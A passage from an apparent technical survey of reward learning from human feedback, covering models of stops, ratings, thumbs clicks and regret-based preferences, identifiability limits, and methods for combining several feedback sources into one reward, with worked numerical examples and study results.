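The two approaches can lead to different conclusions from the same edit. Suppose a user fixes the dose in a medical answer and leaves its clumsy style alone. Leaving the style alone is evidence that the user doesn't care much about it if the options include every edit the user could have made, but not if the only options are the old answer and the new one. The simpler, two-option model is safer when users are in a hurry, because they may leave flaws they do care about.

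### Two ways to read a stop

Under the choice model, a person who switches a robot off prefers stopping to whatever the robot was going to do next. This makes sense if the robot is rolling towards a staircase, but it requires the person to foresee what the robot would have done.

*MAVRL* instead treats a stop as a reaction to mistakes the system has already made. Let the shortfall of a step be the difference in value between the best available action and the action the system took. If nobody has stopped the system before step t, the probability of a stop at that step is

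h(t) = 1 − exp(−λ × total shortfall up to step t)

A higher λ means a stricter supervisor, and the full version can give older mistakes less weight. Suppose λ is 0.1 and an AI agent takes two perfect steps, then makes a mistake of size 3 and another of size 2. The supervisor will not stop the agent at the first two steps and has a 26% chance of stopping it at the third. If the supervisor lets that mistake pass, the chance of a stop at the fourth step is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. The overall probability that the stop comes at step four is 0.74 × 0.39, or 29%.

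These models penalise different behaviour. If a supervisor stops a coding agent just before it deletes a database, the choice model correctly penalises the deletion, while the *MAVRL* model penalises the steps that led up to it. If the supervisor stops the agent after a third botched edit, the *MAVRL* model fits better. A developer could tell these cases apart by asking supervisors to give a short reason for each stop.

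### Ratings as ordered categories

Instead of the squared-error loss, *MAVRL* uses an older statistical model for ratings, the ordered logit, which treats a rating only as a category. The person perceives the reward with some random error, and a set of cutpoints divides the possible values into bands, one for each rating. If the band for a 4 runs from 1 to 2, then

P(rating of 4 | r) = σ(2 − r) − σ(1 − r)

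This comes to 24.5% for an answer with a reward of 1.5 and 15.0% for one with a reward of 0. A rating of 4 therefore favours a reward of 1.5 over a reward of 0 by 1.64 to 1, exactly as much as the win did.

The developer estimates the cutpoints from the data along with the reward. They don't have to be evenly spaced, so the model can represent an annotator who gives a 4 to a wide range of decent answers and saves the 5 for the rare excellent one.

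A rating also limits the reward from above, which a win doesn't. An answer with a reward of 3 would usually get a 5 and would get a 4 only 15.0% of the time, so a 4 also favours a reward of 1.5 over 3, by 1.64 to 1. The win over an answer with a reward of 0 instead favours 3, by about 1.2 to 1. The exception is a rating of 5, which has no upper cutpoint and so can't distinguish an excellent answer from an even better one.

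### Thumbs feedback and expectations

A thumbs-up might seem to mean that an answer is good in absolute terms. Jeon and colleagues instead read praise and punishment relative to what the person expected. Praise stands for what the robot did, and punishment stands for what the person thought it would do. If e is the reward of the answer the person expected, then

P(thumbs up | r) = σ(β[r − e])

This is the same as a rating with two categories and one cutpoint, placed at e. A user who expects little gives a thumbs-up easily, so it reveals less about the answer:

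| Judgement | Probability if the reward is 1.5 | Probability if the reward is 0 | Evidence for 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win over an answer with reward 0 | 81.8% | 50.0% | 1.64 to 1 |
| Rating of 4, cutpoints at 1 and 2 | 24.5% | 15.0% | 1.64 to 1 |
| Thumbs up, expected reward 0 | 81.8% | 50.0% | 1.64 to 1 |
| Thumbs up, expected reward 2 | 37.8% | 11.9% | 3.17 to 1 |

The effect is reversed for a thumbs-down, which favours the lower reward by 2.7 to 1 if the user expected 0, but by only 1.4 to 1 if the user expected 2. This is because a demanding user gives a thumbs-down to most answers anyway.

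Developers rarely know what a user expected. KTO (2024) and BCO (2025), two methods for training language models directly on thumbs feedback, use a reference point that they calculate from the training data. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, give the BCO loss, which KTO's closely resembles:

loss for a thumbs-up = −log σ(r − δ)

loss for a thumbs-down = −log σ(δ − r)

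The reward r is the same as in DPO, and δ is the reference point. KTO sets δ to the average reward of other answers in the same training batch, or to zero if that average is negative. BCO sets δ halfway between the average rewards of liked and disliked answers.

If liked answers average 2 and disliked ones average 0, the BCO reference point is their midpoint, 1, and a thumbs-up favours a reward of 1.5 over 0 by 2.3 to 1. Ma and colleagues note that standard BCO averages the two groups together within each batch, so the reference point drifts towards the larger group's average. If nine in ten answers in the batch had a thumbs-down, the reference point would be 0.2, and a thumbs-up would favour 1.5 over 0 by only 1.7 to 1. Ma and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate running average for each group.

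Their fix makes the reference point steadier but not necessarily more accurate. No version of δ measures what any user expected, and every user in a batch gets the same value. This may be good enough when users have similar expectations, but it is doubtful when expectations vary with the task or rise as a chatbot improves.

### Putting the judgements together

To combine n judgements of different kinds, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

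P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P₁(c₁ | r) × P₂(c₂ | r) × … × Pₙ(cₙ | r)

where

Pᵢ(cᵢ | r) = exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ r(ψᵢ(c′)))

and the sum covers the options for judgement i. The pooled loss for comparisons was a product too, but it used one curve for everything. Here each judgement has its own options, grounding and β, though somebody still has to estimate each β. A developer can also put a different kind of observation model in place of any factor, such as the ordered logit for ratings.

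Suppose the answer in the example wins its comparison, gets a rating of 4 and receives a thumbs-up. If the user expected a reward of 0, the combined evidence for 1.5 over 0 is 1.64 × 1.64 × 1.64, or 4.4 to 1. If the user expected 2, it is 1.64 × 1.64 × 3.17, or 8.5 to 1. A developer who began at even odds would end up 81% sure in the first case and 89% sure in the second, even though the recorded feedback is the same in both.

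This formula drops only one of the four assumptions behind a pooled loss, that all judgements share a scale and level of noise. The judgements must still concern the same reward and be independent given that reward.

### The choice of which feedback to give

Independence can fail when people decide for themselves how to respond. Somebody who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it has revealed more than somebody who had only an off switch. Jeon and colleagues add a factor for this decision:

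P(type i | r) = exp(β₀ Rᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ Rⱼ)

Rᵢ is the average reward of the behaviour that would result if the person gave feedback of type i, and β₀ measures how carefully people choose between types.

One experiment used simulated people who could either correct a robot's route to a goal or switch the robot off. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better response. An algorithm that took the unused option into account inferred with greater confidence that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was better, and the decision not to switch the robot off showed that reaching the goal mattered. After learning from either layout, this algorithm made better decisions in new environments than one that ignored which kind of feedback the person chose.

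The advantage disappeared when the simulated people picked a type of feedback at random. An algorithm that still assumed a deliberate choice did considerably worse than one that ignored the choice. Chatbot users often press whichever button they notice first, so a developer should have some evidence of deliberate choice before using this factor. If the edit button is hidden in a menu, a lack of edits has more to do with the button's placement than with the quality of the answer.

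### Feedback that depends on the learner

Any of these formulas can be wrong about how people behave, and more data doesn't necessarily correct the error. One common mistake is to assume that people's judgment of an action doesn't depend on how the learner usually behaves.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, a detour that avoided the green squares. Participants gave feedback on each step with a slider that ran from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The table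 shows their feedback on the first step of the third round.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked straight through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People used to a bad dog praised the same step that the others punished. A model that treats feedback as a fixed property of the action can't produce this pattern.

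MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people respond to an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the learner would normally do in that situation. This explains the praise for the bad dog, but not the clearly negative feedback for the alright dog, which did exactly what it had done before and so had an advantage of about zero. Participants may have been punishing it for failing to improve. The experiment is strong evidence that people's feedback depends on what they expect from the learner, but weaker evidence that advantage is the right formula for that effect.

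The researchers built an algorithm, COACH, on this idea. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any positive response makes the action more likely. Using a small wheeled robot, they compared COACH with an earlier algorithm, TAMER, which treats each response as a sample of the action's reward. They first used many rapid rewards to train the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. But after they gave a single reward for staying still, the robot began to move forward under TAMER. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered TAMER's estimate of how good staying still was.

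COACH doesn't have that fault, and the robot used it to learn all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that suit COACH. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later showed that COACH can learn poor behaviour from three types of feedback, including advantage feedback. The paper proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

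### Preferences about decisions

Comparisons can go wrong in a similar way when people judge behaviour that takes several steps. The standard model adds up the rewards within each clip and assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond to regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

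regret = best total available at the start − (reward collected + best total still available at the end)

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and another shows it driving two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because it leaves the van seven steps away instead of three, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

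To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, while roads, coins and roadblocks brought smaller gains or losses. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Removing workers who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the payoffs, they could calculate what each model predicted for every pair.

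On held-out preferences, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice people actually made. The regret model was better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

The difference mattered more when data was scarce. The regret model produced near-optimal driving more often with sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, but both models always did with about 180 or more. The standard model's results relied on a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random.

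The two models make the same predictions for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but their predictions differ for AI agents that work through long tasks. An annotator may prefer a clip in which a coding agent has found the bug to one in which another has passed two more tests by luck. If the developer's model adds up only the progress visible in each clip, it will wrongly score the second agent higher.

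### Mistaken options

The choice model can also fail because the developer is wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging hides a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging and high prices.

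Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes to a goal across four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. Each person chose the best route from one set of options, while the robot assumed they had chosen from a different set. The researchers sorted the robot's mistaken assumptions into five classes, by whether the person had access to the best route overall and how the two sets overlapped. For each class they ran 24 cases and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the real options.

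In every class the median loss was zero, so most errors did no harm. When both sets contained the best route and one set was simply larger than the other, the average loss was within 0.04 of zero. The average loss was highest when the person didn't have access to the best route and each set contained routes missing from the other. In that class it was 2.06, slightly more than the value of reaching the goal, and the largest single loss was 24.7. The next worst class had an average loss of 0.23.

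The extreme losses occurred when the person chose the better of two bad routes, but the robot assumed that all the alternatives were better than the chosen route. The person therefore seemed to have picked the worst route available, and the robot inferred that they wanted more lava and a longer journey, when they wanted the opposite.

Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this reversal less likely. But one of their examples shows that this can be risky. A simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's set also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot treated that route as one the person had rejected, and lost 0.67 as a result.

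Written demonstrations for chatbots carry the same risk. An annotator who can't program might answer a request with a careful explanation when a short script would have been better. If the developer assumes the annotator could have written the script, the reward model will learn that people prefer explanations. Asking annotators to skip tasks they can't do well is easier than modelling what each of them can write.

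### What unlimited data leaves open

Even a correct observation model may not be enough to recover the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) offers a general test that treats a kind of feedback as a function that turns a reward into data. If two rewards produce exactly the same data, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them. The developer then needs another kind of feedback, unless both rewards lead to the same result in use, such as the same trained model.

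Applying this test to the formulas for chatbot answers gives the following limits, assuming every formula is correct and the developer knows β where there is noise.

| Unlimited feedback | What it determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free demonstrations | The best answer to each prompt | The order of the rest |
| Error-free comparisons within a prompt | The order of the answers | The size of the gaps |
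| Noisy comparisons within a prompt, or noisy demonstrations | The gaps between answers to the same prompt | How answers to different prompts compare |
| Ratings or thumbs, with the same cutpoints or expectation for every prompt | All gaps, including those across prompts | Where zero lies |
| Thumbs, with an expectation that varies by prompt | The gaps between answers to the same prompt | How answers to different prompts compare |

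Thumbs feedback may be much less informative than it looks. If users expect more from a chatbot on easy questions than on hard ones, a high approval rate on hard questions may reflect low expectations as much as good answers.

Noisy comparisons can reveal how much better one option is than another, while error-free comparisons reveal only which is better. This works when the error rate depends on the size of the difference, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Knox and colleagues show why this can matter. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning W or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if W is above 10, but error-free comparisons of the outcomes can't establish that, because they rank winning first, the safe option second and losing last whether W is 9 or 11.

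Some ambiguities appear only in tasks with several steps. A result from 1999, which Skalse and colleagues build on, shows that certain changes to a reward never alter the best behaviour. For example, without discounting, we could add 10 to a robot's reward when it enters a room and subtract 10 when it leaves or finishes the task there. A developer can't tell from error-free demonstrations whether the reward includes such a change, but this is harmless if the developer only wants the best behaviour.

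By contrast, Knox and colleagues describe a harmful ambiguity. Under the standard model, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length. But if the reward for each step was -1, it is now +1, so the best strategy is to wander forever instead of reaching the goal. Under the regret model, this change does affect people's preferences. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based preferences always determines the best behaviour.

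*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the kinds of feedback directly, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that an expert teacher makes no errors. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards, because each one is preferred to many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, followed in the paper's example by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Jeon and colleagues similarly found in simulations that demonstrations were the most useful at the start and comparisons became more useful later.

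However, Larian and colleagues' proof allows comparisons between any two trajectories, even ones with different starting points. Chatbot annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, which is closer to what the paper calls a correction. A developer who wants the full advantage would have to ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts.

The ranking also depends on which examples people judge. In one of the paper's test environments, stops were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons, because people stopped the robot just before it entered lava, while the two routes in most random pairs crossed the same amount of lava. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in another. For example, if no route in a training grid crosses gravel, feedback there can't show what the person thinks of gravel.

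### Training people to fit the model

A developer can try to make people answer as the existing model assumes, instead of looking for a better model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with summed reward, regret and a related model based on expected outcomes. They tried to change how people turned what they wanted into a preference between two clips, without changing what they wanted.

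One intervention showed people the summed reward or the regret of each clip while they chose between clips. A second trained people to apply a particular model, and a third changed only the wording of the question. The first two made preferences follow the chosen model closely. Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

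The most effective interventions have serious drawbacks. To display the regret of a clip, the developer must already know the reward, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present that method only as a proof of concept. Training is practical, but in a follow-up experiment with a new task, the preferences of people trained on one of the models no longer followed it at all. The researchers suspect that the procedure was too tiring. A developer might therefore have to retrain annotators for every new type of task, which would be expensive for a general-purpose chatbot.

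Training annotators also risks changing their preferences. In a game with fixed payoffs, researchers know what participants are supposed to want. Nobody has such a standard for whether a joke is offensive, so training annotators on that question could replace their views with the developer's. In Coyne's terms, such training suits annotators who extend the designers' judgement, but is much harder to justify for those who provide evidence about public opinion.

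Rewording the question is the easiest intervention and probably the safest. For thumbs feedback, a developer could ask whether a reply is better than a reference reply shown beside it, instead of whether it is good. The developer would then know what the user was comparing the reply with and wouldn't need to estimate what the user expected. But users would have to read two replies, and many who would have clicked a thumb won't bother.

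## Combining several kinds of feedback in one reward

Most developers already have a mixture of feedback, so they can't start again with one well-worded question. A chatbot company may have comparisons from paid annotators, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users, expert-written answers and automatic test results. Training requires a single signal for each answer, so the company has to combine them. There are five common procedures for doing this.

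| Procedure | What it assumes about scale | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Convert everything to comparisons | A win means the same whichever kind of feedback it came from | Large and small improvements get similar reward gaps |
| Add the losses with hand-set weights | The weights match the noise in each kind | Results shift when the developer changes a weight |
| Fit one reward through a separate observation model for each kind | Each model has the right noise level | The shared reward predicts one kind much worse than a reward fitted to that kind alone |
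| Train separate reward models, rescale their outputs and add them | A typical difference matters equally in every reward | One reward rises during training while another stalls |
| Keep one signal as a constraint on another | Somebody can say where the threshold lies | The model refuses too much, or its answers only just pass |

### How equal improvements come to count 4 to 1

Suppose annotators compare medical answers with a β of 2, while users rate email drafts thumbs-up or thumbs-down with a β of 0.5. Improving a medical answer by 1 raises the log-odds that it wins a comparison by 2, while improving an email by 1 raises the log-odds of a thumbs-up by only 0.5. Training code that assumes β = 1 for both will record the first improvement as 2 and the second as 0.5.

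Further training then gives an improvement in medical answers four times the weight of an equal improvement in emails. Suppose a change to the model makes medical answers better by 1 and emails worse by 3, with equal numbers of each. The learned reward doubles the medical gain and halves the email loss, so it rises by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards the change, although the true total falls by 2.

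This error is hard to notice because the learned reward predicts both the medical comparisons and the thumbs clicks well. Testing it on held-out feedback from either topic won't reveal a problem, and collecting more feedback won't help.

Converting the thumbs to comparisons won't help either. If the developer pairs each liked email with a disliked one and calls the liked one the winner, an improvement of 1 still changes the log-odds by 0.5. Hand-set weights don't help much more. Multiplying the email loss by 4 gives the emails more influence on the fit, but the gap that fits them best is still 0.5. A weight matters mainly where two kinds of feedback cover the same or similar answers and the fitted reward has to compromise between them. Even there, the weight implies an assumption about noise. For example, giving squared error on ratings a weight of 1/(2s²) corresponds to assuming random errors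 with a standard deviation of s, so halving the weight means assuming noisier ratings.

Rescaling each reward to the same spread fixes the example if quality varies by the same amount in both topics. But suppose medical answers typically differ in quality by 4 and emails by 1. After rescaling, both typical differences count as 1, so a true improvement of 1 adds 0.25 to the reward in medicine and 1 in email, which is a 4-to-1 error in the other direction.

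Separate observation models give the right answer if the developer knows each β, or at least their ratio. The developer could find the ratio by having the annotators compare some of the emails too, but only if the annotators are as reliable on emails as on medicine and want the same things from an email as the users do.

### Measuring β for each kind

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether it is worth measuring β instead of leaving it at 1. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or stops in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where the reward depended on the colours. Each simulated person first gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards. The researchers fitted β to this data, then used the fitted β to infer a new reward from five more pieces of feedback.

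They measured the result by regret, scaled so that 0 means the learned reward led to behaviour as good as the true one and 1 means it did no better than random movement. In one test, the simulated demonstrators were short-sighted and also paid too much attention to the most intense moments. Regret was 0.37 with β left at 1 and 0.11 with a fitted β, compared with 0.05 for an algorithm that knew the exact biases. The standard errors were about 0.1. Fitting β alone therefore removed most of the extra regret, even though the mistakes were systematic and not just random noise. But it brought no improvement when the simulated demonstrators were too optimistic about where their moves would lead.

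Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose one option is better by 1 and somebody picks the other by mistake. If the developer assumes β = 1, that choice is evidence, by 2.7 to 1, that the chosen option is the one that's better by 1. With β = 5, the ratio is 148 to 1, and it may take many correct choices to undo the mistake. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when a good estimate isn't available.

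That advice doesn't apply to the medical example, where assuming a β of 1 instead of 2 doubled the learned gap. In the grid, every candidate reward had the same overall size, so a low β could not inflate one topic relative to another. Even there, guessing low left regret about the same but made the estimated reward values less accurate. A developer who only needs to pick the best action can tolerate this inaccuracy more easily than one who has to weigh medical answers against emails.

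The value of β also affects which kind of feedback is worth collecting. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high. When β was low, comparisons were more informative, even when β was the same for both and even though a demonstrator passes over many more alternatives.

The earlier example shows why. In that example, an answer with a reward of either 1.5 or 0 faced one alternative in a comparison and nine in a demonstration, and every alternative had a reward of 0. The table gives the average information from a single judgement in bits, where one bit would settle whether the answer's reward is 1.5 or 0.

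| β | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

If somebody writes the answer in question, that is stronger evidence than the answer winning a comparison. But a careless writer will usually write one of the other nine, from which we learn little. A comparison always shows the annotator the answer. So if annotators find a task hard to do themselves, as many would with writing a legal contract, comparisons are probably a better use of their time.

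Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. To make demonstrations difficult, the researchers had the piece keep sliding in its last direction and ran the game at six steps a second. They fitted β on four of a person's rewards and tested it on the fifth. A fitted β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference to learning from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people found easy. The benefit was clearest when the algorithm could choose the kind of feedback (p = 0.0001), because it could avoid relying on poor demonstrations.

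Seven people are too few to say much about how large the benefit would be elsewhere. The researchers also told them how many points each colour was worth, which isn't possible for humour or tact. A chatbot developer could calibrate on questions with known answers, such as arithmetic or drug doses, but an annotator's β for doses may be a poor guide to their β for jokes.

### Separate rewards or a shared one

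In an early project that combined demonstrations with comparisons, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained software to play nine video games without access to the score. The software first imitated an expert's play, then improved using a reward model trained on comparisons of short clips. In some versions, the researchers also converted the demonstrations into comparisons by pairing each early clip of the software's play with a clip of the expert's and automatically recording the expert's as preferred.

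The combination beat pure imitation in seven games. The automatic comparisons helped in three games that are hard to explore, but did harm in Breakout, where the expert hadn't played well. They always favored the expert, even where a real comparison might not have. The researchers called the scale of the learned reward arbitrary and regularly reset its standard deviation to 0.05, a value found by trial and error. This was a reasonable way to keep training stable with a single reward for a single game, but it doesn't determine how much one reward should count against another.

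Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback, then averaged the models' outputs. A second version gave a model less weight when its output was uncertain. The researchers simulated all the feedback, generating 10,000 pieces of each kind: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gave a score to a group of similar situations instead of to one piece of behaviour. The ten test environments included simulated walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving.

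For a running robot called HalfCheetah, averaging the models' outputs did as well as the best single kind of feedback, but for a two-legged walker it was no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. In pilot runs with HalfCheetah, the researchers noticed that the outputs were on different scales, so they standardised them before averaging. Every pair of models that left out corrections then did better than either model alone. Corrections had been the weakest kind of feedback, and including them made the average worse because averaging provides no way to identify a bad model.

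Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well a robot trained on it would perform. A developer choosing between procedures therefore can't rank the combined rewards just by how closely they match trusted scores. The developer has to train with each one and look at the resulting behaviour.

*MAVRL* instead fits one reward to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, with a separate observation model for each. A neural network estimates the reward for each action, along with how uncertain that estimate is. Each round of training goes as follows:

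1. The algorithm draws a possible reward from the network's estimates.
2. It calculates how probable the recorded feedback would be if that reward were correct, using the observation model for each kind.
3. It adds the logarithms of these probabilities and adjusts the network to raise the total.

Two other terms keep the estimates from becoming extreme and make them consistent with a second network, which predicts an action's long-term value. The algorithm needs this network because its models of demonstrations and stops depend on that value.

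The researchers tested the method on three small grids and three standard control tasks. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour scores 0 and training on the true reward scores roughly 100. The table omits two control tasks on which nearly everything scored close to 100. Its last two columns come from a separate test in which every method had the same total amount of feedback.

| Task | Best single kind | Separate rewards, averaged | All four kinds, one reward | Best single kind, equal budget | All four kinds, equal budget |
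|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grid | 84.1 | 54.9 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Sparse grid | 95.0 | 94.1 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Trap grid | 78.3 | 47.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Lunar lander | 115.7 | 59.9 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

The shared reward did better than averaging separate rewards on all four tasks, and by a wide margin on three. This is the best evidence here for fitting a shared reward. The method also matched or beat a slower, more exact way of fitting the same kind of model, and on the grids it used about a thirtieth of the computation.

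The case for using all four kinds of feedback is weaker. In the main test, the combination had as much feedback as the four single-kind versions put together. With a budget of 64 pieces of feedback on each grid, it did no better than the best single kind on one grid and worse on the other two. On the cliff and sparse grids, demonstrations with ratings did better than all four kinds, scoring 99.1 and 88.2. So a developer with a fixed budget may do better with two kinds that make up for each other's gaps than with a little of all four. However, the grid scores are noisy, with standard errors of up to about 12 points, and the researchers tuned each version by its score on the true task, which a developer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do.

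The paper presents the absence of hand-set weights between kinds of feedback as a main advantage. The formula has no such weights, but some weighting remains. As written, the training objective averages over the judgements within each kind, so 640 comparisons would count no more than 64. Multiplying the probabilities of all the judgements instead would give the larger set ten times the influence. The noise levels also act as weights, since assuming a higher β makes each judgement count for more.

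### What simulated feedback can't establish

The *MAVRL* experiments simulated feedback with the same formulas that the algorithm uses to interpret it, which are the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons, the ordered logit for ratings, and the accumulating-mistakes formula for stops. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can recover a reward when feedback follows its formulas, but not whether people's feedback does. The paper lists real human feedback as future work.

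The researchers tested what happens when the algorithm assumes the wrong noise levels. For comparisons, ratings and stops, the combination kept at least 90% of its score on the cliff and sparse grids, even though the scores of some versions that used only one kind of feedback collapsed. But the combination was less robust to wrong assumptions about demonstrations. When the simulated demonstrator moved almost at random (β = 0.1) and the algorithm assumed a very careful one (β = 10), the score fell from 100 to 38 on the cliff grid and to 50 on the sparse one.

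Each grid had only one demonstration among 385 pieces of feedback, yet a single bad one could do this much damage. Averaging within each kind of feedback may partly explain this, because it lets one demonstration count as much as 64 comparisons. The result also fits Ghosal and colleagues' warning about overestimating β. A developer who combines a few expert answers with thousands of comparisons should check how removing one expert answer changes the trained model.

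Simulation can also favour one kind of feedback over another. In experiments by Metz and colleagues, descriptions were generally among the best single kinds of feedback, but the researchers made each description by averaging the true reward over a group of similar situations. People would have to know the reward very precisely to give such descriptions.

The evidence from real people is thin and less encouraging. Most of the comparisons in the Atari project came from a program that knew the game's score, but Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to make them. The contractors' feedback was better than the program's in one game and clearly worse in three. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they seem to have also rewarded behaviour that looked promising. In some games this led the software to get stuck repeating movements that never scored. The contractors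 were in effect using a different criterion from the one in the observation model, and simulated feedback would never have revealed this.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing mixed human feedback on chatbots. They found that training on ratings first and then on comparisons worked slightly better than training on ratings alone. But the same annotators gave both the ratings and the comparisons, and they could see both answers as they did so. The result is therefore little evidence of how well comparisons would combine with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks or corrections from a different group of people.

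### When two sources contradict each other

Fitting a shared reward can go badly wrong if one of the sources is simply mistaken. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but her past bookings suggest that she wants the cheapest. The first source implies a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and the second implies the reverse. There are four flights:

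| Flight | Reward from what Alice says | Reward from her past bookings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

Averaging picks the five-hour flight, which neither source ranks first. That may be a decent compromise, but the assistant's confidence in it is a bigger problem. Suppose the developer treats each source as a measurement of Alice's true weights with a standard deviation of 1, and multiplies the probabilities in the usual way. The result is −5 for both weights, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The assistant is now more certain than it was with either source alone, so it would have no reason to ask Alice what she wants, even though these weights are very unlikely according to both sources.

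Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the combined estimate to become less certain when sources conflict. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts from two rewards that the developer has already learned and works with the behaviour each one leads to:

1. Simulate behaviour that is close to the best possible under each reward.
2. Choose a random proportion, such as 30% to 70%, and mix the two sets of behaviour accordingly.
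3. Find the reward that best explains the mixture.
4. Repeat with other proportions to build up a range of plausible rewards.

The researchers prove that, measured by the true reward, following any reward in this range does at least as well as following the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest, since both originals may be poor, but adding the rewards together doesn't provide it. Working with behaviour also reduces the scale problem, because doubling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best under it.

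The researchers compared MIRD, a variant of it and five simpler methods in a small simulated kitchen. In one test, one reward favoured cake and the other favoured avocado toast. Both foods start from dough, so it was sensible to make the dough and then wait for more information. The researchers varied the cake reward from 0.01 to 0.7 while keeping the toast reward at 1. MIRD and its variant were the least likely to follow the larger reward just because it was larger, although they sometimes did nothing.

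No method did well on every test. MIRD assumes that the right behaviour lies somewhere between what the two rewards recommend, so it fails if both are wrong in the same direction. The variant considers more possibilities, so it is less decisive. The researchers also warn that the method could require too much computation outside toy problems, since each plausible reward needs its own round of learning. A chatbot developer could apply the same idea with less computation by keeping separate reward models and sending people the answers on which the models disagree most.

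### Constraints in chatbot training

Chatbot developers who use separate annotation pipelines have to combine several rewards. Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the safety score if it had marked the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A high helpfulness score therefore couldn't make up for a clearly unsafe answer, as it could have in a weighted sum.

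Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published the same year, maximises a helpfulness reward while keeping the average of a separate harm score below a limit. The algorithm increases the weight on harm when the average is above the limit and reduces it when the average is below. The developer therefore sets a limit instead of a weight, which is easier to explain and to check. But the average can stay below the limit while some answers are harmful. If the limit is 0, a score of −3 on one answer offsets a score of 2 on another.

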